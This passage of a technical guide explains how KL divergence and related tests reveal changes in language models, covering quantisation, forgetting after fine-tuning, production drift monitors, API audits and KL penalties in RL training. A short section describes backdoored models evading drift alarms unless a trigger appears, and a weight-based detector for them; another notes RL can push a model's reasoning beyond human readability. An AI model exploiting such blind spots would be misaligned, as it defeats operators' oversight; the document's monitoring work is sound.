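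Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a wrong answer has to change to the one correct option to produce a gain, while a correct answer can change to any other option to produce a loss. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's lower confidence when it is wrong. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the probability gap between the two most likely options averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Smaller gaps are easier to overturn, and one 4-bit version of the model changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones.

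Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 such questions right. At these rates, the 4-bit version gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes its answer on 53 of the 400 that the original got wrong. If the other three options are equally likely, a third of those 53 answers become correct, a gain of 18. If half become correct, the gain is 26. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, although around 50 answers have switched between right and wrong.

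Whether these switches matter depends on how the model will be used. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement, so any change in its answers counts against it. That standard is right for someone who needs to reproduce earlier outputs, but someone who only needs correct answers has no reason to object to changes that improve accuracy.

Dutta and colleagues also used GPT-4 to grade longer answers to 80 two-part questions. The original 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.43 out of 10 and its six quantised versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23, but some quantised versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as "only a warning" that may or may not lead to visible degradation in a particular use.

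### Equal KL with unequal damage

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) studied changes in single tokens rather than whole answers, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was almost equal to the mean total variation distance per token, with a median ratio of 1.05. For a given model and text, this share was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL, so halving the KL removes only about 29% of the changed tokens.

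The number of changed tokens to expect from a given mean KL also depends on how the KL is spread over the text. Suppose two texts both have a mean KL of 0.04 nats. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.04, so the square root of the KL averages 0.2. In the second, one token in 16 has a KL of 0.64 and the rest have zero, so the square root averages 0.05. We would expect about a quarter as many changed tokens in the second text.

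It is risky to compare KL scores from different reports. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When both models came from the same original and were tested on the same text, the one with the lower KL had more changed tokens in 0.2% of pairs. Across different original models and texts, this kind of mismatch occurred in 10.8% of pairs for KL and 1.3% for total variation distance.

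Knowing how many tokens changed isn't enough to tell how much accuracy changed. Almeida Felicio compared two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B, both with a KL of 0.10 nats on school mathematics problems and almost the same rate of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, reduced accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. Wanda, which also considers how strongly each weight's input is activated, raised accuracy by 4.8 points. This gap is much larger than any among the near-original Qwen and Devstral versions, and benchmark noise is unlikely to explain it.

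### Where reasoning branches

The effect of a changed token depends partly on its role in the text. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its 3-bit quantised version on the same contexts, computed the forward KL at each position, and averaged it for each token that the quantised model had sampled at least 50 times.

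Many of the tokens with the highest KL were words that open a new line of reasoning or express doubt, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest KL. KL also had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the entropy of the original model's next-token distribution.

Some of this correlation would arise from almost any disturbance. Suppose quantisation shifts the log-odds between two possible tokens by 0.5. If the original model gave each token a probability of 0.5, the KL is 0.031 nats. If it gave one of them 0.999 and the shift makes that token less likely, the KL is 0.00015 nats, about 200 times smaller. Equal disturbances therefore produce most of their KL where the original model's probability was already split between tokens. In written reasoning, those are often the points where the model could either continue or try something else.

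Quantisation reduced the model's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased the average length of its reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors, after adjusting its instructions until its labels matched human ones more than 95% of the time. Errors in which the model reached the correct answer then abandoned it rose from 19 to 139, more than half of the quantised model's 265 errors. A score on the original model's responses can't reflect the extra length, because those responses have already ended.

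Not every quantised model behaved this way. Another 3-bit method kept accuracy at 71.6% with 6,800 tokens of reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average with the method that had badly damaged the small model.

To test whether the branching words contribute to the problem, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 of them at every step of generation. For the small model, this shortened the reasoning by 12–23%, averaged over several quantisation methods and benchmarks, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. In the 3-bit version, the penalty removed up to 58% of the errors in which the model reached the correct answer but then abandoned it. Penalising 50 random tokens had little effect, while penalising the tokens with the lowest KL made reasoning up to 41% longer and reduced accuracy.

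This is good evidence that branching words affect length and errors, but it doesn't show that the divergence at those words caused the failures. Lotfi and colleagues chose the 50 words for their meaning and left out some with high KL, such as "so". Suppressing mathematical symbols would probably also harm an unquantised model.

### Swapping tokens between two models

A more direct test is to generate text with one model but take some of the tokens from the other. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba ran this test on Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it further trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which allows larger changes.

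The team compared next-token distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL from an equal mixture of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, so its values aren't directly comparable with KL. On text from the trained models, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, changed the distributions at many more positions.

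In the swapping experiment, one model wrote the response, but wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, the other model chose the token. The team limited the number of such interventions and recorded how many it took to reach the other model's accuracy. The results for the 2024 problems of the AIME, a mathematics competition, were:

| Model writing the response | Model choosing the swapped tokens | Tokens actually changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
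|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, changing 13 tokens per response (1.5%) raised the original model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions increased, so no single token was decisive. Most replacement tokens looked reasonable in context, even when they led the model to a wrong answer.

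These experiments provide much stronger evidence than a correlation would, because the team changed the tokens and observed the effect. But each swap altered the context for everything that followed, and the procedure had to run both models throughout the response to decide where to swap. The experiments therefore don't show that someone could find 38 important tokens in advance and ignore the rest.

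A per-token average can be misleading. Suppose the KL is 0.3 nats at 4% of positions and zero everywhere else. The mean is 0.012 nats, about the same as for the 5-bit versions of Qwen3.6 on Wikipedia text. Those versions scored much like the other versions close to the original. But if the 4% are choices that determine whether a solution succeeds, accuracy could change threefold with the same average KL.

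### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the new training data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposed that the forward KL from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets.

Their main evidence comes from a small network trained to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. A quadratic curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL, 80% for total variation distance and 34–58% for measures of weight change. They then calculated which training labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning,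 which is evidence that KL helps cause forgetting in this network.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variance. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. They say they don't know why a larger KL on the new task would disrupt older abilities.

The relationship was weaker in later tests. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across models, tasks and training methods, so a linear fit on KL explains about 27% of the variance in forgetting. A rank correlation calculated from the 18 results in the paper's table is almost the same, at 0.54, so the weak fit isn't due to a few extreme values.

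Within each task, reinforcement learning produced both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. KL was a much less reliable guide to forgetting when compared between tasks. One 1.5-billion-parameter model had a KL of 3.0 after supervised training on general-knowledge questions and lost 14 points on other tasks. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, the same model had a KL of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points. Some of the KL values exceed 800 nats, so they are probably totals over whole responses, and these totals grow with response length.

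*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Neither finding is strong evidence, because there are only six results for each combination of model and task.

The training procedure may matter more than the source of the text. When Piskorz and colleagues distilled small models at a low learning rate, average performance on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2–14.0 points, whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's. This suggests that training on a model's own text isn't enough to prevent forgetting. The result is still compatible with a link between KL and forgetting, because a higher learning rate probably also moves the model further from its starting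 point.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the forward KL on the original model's responses to an *old* task limits how much performance on that task can fall. This is a more limited connection, similar to the earlier bounds for rewards in a fixed range. Controlling KL on the new task helps only if the new data are close enough to the old. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that there are too many old tasks to measure KL on all of them. An evaluator can still measure it on the tasks that matter most to users, which is more reliable than extrapolating from the new task.

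### Reading large and small scores

For compressed copies of a model, a large KL divergence from the original is good evidence of damage. All 14 Devstral versions with a KL above 0.2 nats had a composite score of 0.672 or lower, while every version close to the original scored at least 0.690. The worst version had a KL of 3.5 nats and a composite score of 0.089. The KL at which damage becomes visible depends on the model and the text, so an evaluator needs some benchmark results for similar versions before setting a cut-off.

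After fine-tuning, a large score may reflect the intended change. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that when training rewards only the final answer, the forward KL from human language to the model can grow without limit while the expected reward stays the same or rises. Such a model would pass a test of its answers even if people could no longer follow its reasoning. The evaluator therefore has to check what changed as well as whether accuracy fell.

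A small score is evidence only that the models make similar predictions on text like the text scored. It can't rule out a harmful change at a few important tokens or in contexts that the text doesn't contain. When two versions are both close to the original, their scores are not a reason to prefer one over the other. An evaluator should instead run both on the intended tasks and count gains and losses separately.

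Some changed answers may have nothing to do with the model's weights. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the changes caused by switching software, restarting the system or using different batches. If 100 of 1,000 answers change after quantisation, but 30 change when the original model runs again under different serving conditions, about 70 changes are attributable to quantisation.

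## Setting up a monitor and reading its alarms

Someone who operates a model for months has to repeat these measurements and decide each time whether a higher score reflects a real change in the model. A monitor should score both P's text and Q's text, because each can reveal changes that the other misses. P should be the version the operator approved for release, even if it is quantised. Measuring against the full-precision original would add a constant divergence that could hide a small new fault.

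### The steps in order

1. Sample one response from P to each prompt in a fixed set, with the product's chat template and decoding rule. Save the token IDs instead of the text, because converting text back to tokens can split it differently. Also save P's predictions at every response position.
2. At each check, feed the stored responses to Q through the serving system and compute the forward KL from the saved predictions.
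3. Have Q generate a fresh response to each prompt, run both models on these responses, and compute the reverse KL.
4. Before the first real check, run steps 2 and 3 about 20 times with P in the place of Q, at different hours and on different servers. This self-comparison shows how high the scores get when nothing has changed.
5. For each set of responses, set alarm thresholds for the mean KL, an upper percentile and the highest single position.

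Step 2 needs only the saved predictions, while step 3 needs a trusted copy of P at every check.

Nikolić and colleagues calculate that saving P's complete predictions takes about 485 KB per position, for a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens at 16 bits per token. Saving only the 60 most probable tokens takes 480 bytes, with four bytes for each token's ID and four for its log-probability. For 500 responses averaging 400 tokens, this reduces the total from 97 GB to 96 MB.

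Their score rescales each model's top 60 token probabilities to sum to one. If one of P's top 60 tokens is missing from Q's, the formula uses a log-probability of −10 for Q. This keeps the score finite, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary. Because Q is running during the check, the evaluator can avoid this penalty by looking up Q's actual probabilities for all 60 saved tokens and grouping all other tokens into a residual category.

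### Noise when nothing has changed

Identical requests to the same model often return slightly different probabilities. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the main cause is that the batch size varies with the load on the server. A different batch size can change the order of the additions inside the model, and therefore the rounding. Another common explanation is that graphics processors add numbers in an unpredictable order, but the paper shows that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

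These differences can change the generated text. When the lab requested the same greedy completion 1,000 times from a 235-billion-parameter model, it got 80 different texts, which shared their first 102 tokens. With software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

The self-comparison should therefore run under normal production load, since an idle test machine would make the noise look too small. Mixture-of-experts models need particular care because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Li, Liu and colleagues give an example in which two systems with the same weights assign a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The KL from the first system to the second at that position is at least 5.9 nats.

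### A monitor with numbers

Suppose the monitor uses 500 prompts with 400-token responses, or 200,000 positions per set. The operator sets each threshold for the mean KL at 2.93 standard deviations above the average of 20 self-comparisons. If the scores are normally distributed, each threshold has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, allowing for the uncertainty from having only 20 runs. The table compares the usual scores with those after two changes to the model, assuming the new divergence adds to the noise.

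| Statistic (nats) | P against itself | Threshold | Q starts to loop | Q stops asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses, mean | 0.00100 | 0.00115 | 0.00109 | **0.00166** |
| Stored responses, 99.9th percentile | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | **0.26** |
| Stored responses, highest position | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fresh responses, mean | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | **0.0061** | 0.0011 |
| Fresh responses, 99.9th percentile | 0.05 | 0.06 | **0.64** | 0.05 |
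| Fresh responses, highest position | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

**The alarm fires on fresh responses but not on stored ones.** In the first case, P enters a loop once in a million tokens and Q once in 10,000. As in the earlier loop example, P leaves a loop with probability 0.5 per token and Q with probability 0.01. The stored responses probably contain no loops, so they show the change only as a slightly different probability of entering one. But about 20 of the 500 fresh responses enter a loop, and 0.75% of all fresh positions are inside one. The mean rises to six times its usual value. The 99th percentile would not have shown the change, because fewer than 1% of positions are affected.

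**The alarm goes off on stored responses but not on fresh ones.** In the second case, P opens 5% of its replies with a clarifying question and Q only 0.01%, with no other difference. At the first token, the forward KL is 0.262 nats and the reverse KL is 0.051. Divided over 400 tokens, the forward KL is still large enough to set off the alarm, but the reverse KL isn't. Nearly all of Q's replies are of a kind that P also writes often, so they contain little evidence of the behaviour that has nearly disappeared.

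Neither change sets off the alarm for single positions, which is meant for isolated faults, such as a damaged entry for one rare token that causes a KL of 5 nats at one stored position. This fault adds only 0.000025 nats to the mean and barely changes the 99.9th percentile, since 200 positions lie above it. Rounding can also set off the alarm by changing which expert is used, so the next step is to run the same response several times. A damaged weight gives a high KL every time, while a rounding effect usually appears in only some of the runs.

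If the system returns log-probabilities only for sampled tokens, Li, Liu and colleagues recommend k2 for single positions and k3 for averages. When one model gives a token 100 times the probability that the other does, k2 is 10.6 nats whichever model gives the higher probability. k3 is 3.6 nats if the higher probability comes from the model that produced the text and 94 nats if it comes from the other, so a single k3 threshold would be much easier to cross in the second case.

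None of these alarms can detect the backdoors described earlier unless a prompt contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, record the range of activations that normal traffic produces along these directions, and flag anything outside that range. Across nine backdoor set-ups, this caught 93–100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs. The method requires the weights of both models, which customers of an API don't have.

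### Correcting for repeated checks

Checking six statistics daily makes 2,190 tests a year. If each test has a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the operator can expect about 11 false alarms a year. To reduce that number, the operator can repeat the check whenever a statistic crosses its threshold and raise the alarm only if it crosses again. If the two runs are independent, the chance that both cross the threshold by accident is 0.005², or 0.000025 per test, which is about one false alarm in 18 years.

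The alternative is a stricter threshold. Dividing a 5% yearly false-alarm rate by 2,190 gives a threshold of about 4.1 standard deviations, but 20 self-comparisons are too few to show whether the scores still follow a normal distribution that far from the mean. Repeating the check can miss an intermittent fault, so the operator should keep a record of unconfirmed alarms. Several in one month would be suspicious.

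Detecting small, lasting changes requires a statistic that accumulates evidence across checks, such as a CUSUM chart. At each check, the chart takes the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds its usual value, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With an alarm threshold of 5, the chart takes about ten checks on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. The 4.1 threshold for single checks would take about 1,000.

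### A fixed reference set in practice

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering science questions and solving arithmetic problems. After each stage, they measured each model's average accuracy on all three tasks and its reverse KL from the original model on a fixed set of reference prompts, which they never used for training.

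| Model | KL after each stage (nats) | Average accuracy after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02, 3.68, 8.02 | 52%, 44%, 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47, 0.37, 3.27 | 52%, 61%, 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49, 0.66, 3.80 | 54%, 58%, 49% |

The KL rose sharply when the models learned arithmetic, and accuracy fell at the same time. But a high KL didn't always mean a model was worse than at the start. Judging by the published scores, Qwen began with an average accuracy of about 38% and ended 21 points higher, despite a KL of 3.27. Over 18 checkpoints, the correlation between KL and accuracy was −0.68. It was −0.85 with the tasks in the order above and only −0.29 in the reverse order, so Paula and colleagues recommend KL for describing drift but not yet for setting thresholds.

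The study measured KL only at the first token after each prompt. The training answers were just a letter or a number, so part of the divergence may come from models learning to start with the answer instead of a sentence. Measuring KL over whole responses, including newly generated ones, would help distinguish a change in answer format from other changes.

### Would a monitor have caught Anthropic's faults?

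Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that degraded the responses of Claude models in August and September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults went unnoticed internally for too long. They were in the serving infrastructure, so comparing the weights with the approved version would not have detected them.

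**Requests sent to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a longer context window. According to InfoQ (2025), the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. If the wrong servers' predictions differed by an extra 0.01 nats per token, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would raise the mean on stored responses in the monitor above from 0.00100 to 0.00108, which is below the threshold. At 16%, the mean would be 0.0026, which would clearly trigger the alarm.

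Computing a mean for each response would work better at the lower rate. About four of the 500 responses would have a mean near 0.011 instead of 0.001, and the chance that a sample contains no such responses is only 2%. But the monitor's requests have to follow the same routes as users' requests. If the system keeps each session on one server, 500 requests in a single session may test only that server.

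On 25 August, a configuration error on some servers began to cause faults during token generation. The system sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Scoring the stored responses might not have revealed this, because a server can use different code to process existing text than to generate new text.

Fresh responses would have contained the wrong characters if the sample included affected requests. The simplest alarm for this error tracks the lowest probability that P assigns to any sampled token. If P assigns a Thai character a probability of 10⁻⁸, its negative log-probability is 18.4 nats. That is easy to spot at a single position but adds only 0.00009 nats to an average over 200,000 tokens. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

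**Faulty token selection.** The third fault was a compiler bug in an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. InfoQ reports that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A fault at this stage can make the system pick the wrong tokens even when the model's predictions are correct. If the monitor reads the predictions before token selection, it can show a normal KL from P's predictions on both stored and fresh text.

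To detect such a fault, the evaluator can compare each sampled token's negative log-probability under P with the entropy of P's prediction at that position. If the tokens come from P, the difference averages zero. Suppose P gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every position, and the fault removes the first token from consideration 1% of the time. The average difference is then 0.0058 nats, which is more than four standard errors above zero with 200,000 tokens (the standard error is 0.0013). The calculation must use the same temperature and truncation as the sampler.

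InfoQ quotes Anthropic saying that the bugs produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". Scoring each type of hardware separately would make such faults easier to find, since an average over all platforms dilutes the effect of a fault on only one.

### Testing an API from its text

Customers often receive only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether an API's responses come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy. Their statistic, a form of maximum mean discrepancy, is based on how often two responses to a prompt have the same token at the same position. For one prompt, the distance it estimates is

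distance = Σₜ Σᵥ ( Pₜ(v) − Qₜ(v) )²

Here Pₜ(v) is the probability that a response from P has token v at position t. To get a p-value, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the two samples many times, recompute the distance each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed one.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt, the test detected quantised or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its main weakness is that it compares each position separately. If P writes "a a" or "b b" with equal probability, and Q writes "a b" or "b a" with equal probability, the distance is zero, although they never produce the same response.

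Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. They accepted an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Every endpoint from Perplexity failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the three authors co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team discloses this in the paper and says it didn't share the work with any provider before publication.

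*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the same test much less effective. For smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, the rate expected by chance. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large if they ran on different software. The 77.4% figure is a median over several kinds of change, and Gao and colleagues' test was weak against 16-bit weights, so the detection rate for mild quantisation may be far lower.

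Other tests suit different kinds of access. *DiFR* describes a rank-based test for auditors with a local copy of the model, who draw one response from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then check whether the API's tokens rank where they would by chance. If the provider also shares its random seed, the auditor can compare individual tokens with the ones the reference would have sampled, instead of whole distributions. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each tool in a set of standard situations. With enough samples, this detects any difference in those choices, but not differences in what the agent writes.

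All these tests check whether two distributions are identical. With enough data, they will flag harmless rounding differences, and they will pass a damaged model if there is too little data. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) instead starts by assuming that the distance exceeds a chosen tolerance and requires evidence that it is within the tolerance. An operator could set the tolerance just above the distance found when comparing P with itself.

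### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter gateway did so. Their test sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output, ten times on each of two occasions. It averages the log-probability of each returned token on each occasion, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

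The test used 290 altered versions of five small models. The table gives the AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| First-token log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' text test | 0.670 | $146 |

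The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so it is uncertain whether the method is more accurate than the algebra questions, but the difference in cost is very large. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though all three had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. They reported a change only if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of them, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The method compares each day with the day before, so it is poorly suited to detecting gradual drift, which comparison with a fixed reference would reveal.

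Unlike a KL divergence, the score gives every returned token equal weight, so a shift in a token with probability 0.0001 counts as much as the same shift in one with probability 0.5. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A first-token test can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a different tendency to end the response. It works best as a lightweight check, run often and followed by a fuller comparison when it finds a difference.

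### KL during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is Q and the starting model is usually P. Training software often logs the reverse KL between them on responses that Q generates. To find faults, it is just as useful to compare how the same weights behave in the system that generates responses and in the one that updates the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that the two systems use different numerical formats and methods of calculation, and that generation may also lag several updates behind.

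The KL between the two systems should stay near the level measured when a system is compared with itself. A sudden rise points to a fault or outdated weights, even if the KL from the starting model looks normal. This divergence falls to zero when the two systems' calculations match exactly, according to Adnane Errazine's summary of Thinking Machines Lab's work.

**The missing effect on later contexts.** A correct KL value doesn't guarantee that the penalty based on it works. Let rₜ be the log-ratio log( Q(yₜ | cₜ)/P(yₜ | cₜ) ). Tang and Munos derive the gradient of the sequence-level KL with respect to Q's parameters:

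∇KL(Q||P) = E[ Σₜ ∇log Q(yₜ | cₜ) · (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) ], with responses drawn from Q

Each token's gradient is multiplied by the sum of the log-ratios at that position and all later ones, because choosing a token also changes which contexts follow. If you differentiate a sum of per-token KLs on text that has already been generated, you keep only the log-ratio at that position, rₜ, and treat the later contexts as fixed.

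The two-step yes-or-no example shows the difference. If q is Q's probability of "no", the reverse sequence-level KL is

q · log(q/0.1) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/0.9) + 0.368 · q

The last term is the divergence that follows a "no". A per-token loss leaves this term out when adjusting q, so it pushes q towards the reference value of 0.1. If the predictions after "no" stay the same, the full KL is lowest at q = 0.071, because generating "no" less often reduces the expected later divergence. In the loop example, the missing term would push down Q's probability of entering loops.

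Tang and Munos tested this by distilling a 70-billion-parameter model into one with 8 billion. Differentiating k3 barely reduced the sequence-level KL. A correct per-token gradient reduced it, and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster. When they used the penalty to keep an 8-billion-parameter model close to its starting point, the choice of gradient made little difference.

**Reward or loss.** Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two ways of applying the penalty. Software can subtract the KL estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination:

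| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct for the sequence-level KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Per-token forward KL on Q's text | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the logged KL is a valid estimate, but the penalty has no average effect on the updates and only adds noise to them. With k1 in the reward, the training algorithm applies the total log-ratio to every token, so the penalty includes each token's effect on later contexts.

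At the lowest penalty strength, k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss, the combination GRPO made popular. The average relative improvement was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on out-of-domain science questions for Qwen, and 15.9% and 3.7% for Llama. Shah and colleagues also trained models on responses generated by versions several updates old. None of the four gradients is correct in that setting, but the two stable combinations still prevented the instability seen without a penalty.

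### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| KL rises on stored responses only | Q has stopped doing something P did | Read the stored responses with the highest total KL |
| KL rises on fresh responses only | New behaviour, such as loops or a change of language | Read the fresh responses with the highest total KL and compare lengths |
| KL rises on both from the first token | Wrong model version, chat template or numerical format | Compare the token IDs and settings, then run P on the same server |
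| One position is very high but the averages are normal | Change of expert, or a damaged weight | Run the same response several times |
| KL is normal, but P gives the sampled tokens unusually low probability | Fault in token selection, or different sampling settings | Compare the tokens' negative log-probabilities with P's entropy |
| An alarm comes and goes | A few faulty servers, or a fault that depends on load | Split the scores by server, hardware and hour |
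| First-token log-probabilities change but the text doesn't | New software, a tokenizer change or a small model update | Compare full responses to realistic prompts |
| KL rises between the generation and training systems | Outdated weights, different numerical formats or changes of expert | Load the same weights into both and score the same text |
| KL from the starting model keeps rising despite a stronger penalty | The software differentiates k1 in the loss | Move k1 to the reward |
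| Users complain but all scores are normal | The prompts don't cover the problem, or the monitor doesn't reach the affected servers | Add the users' prompts and send them by the same route |
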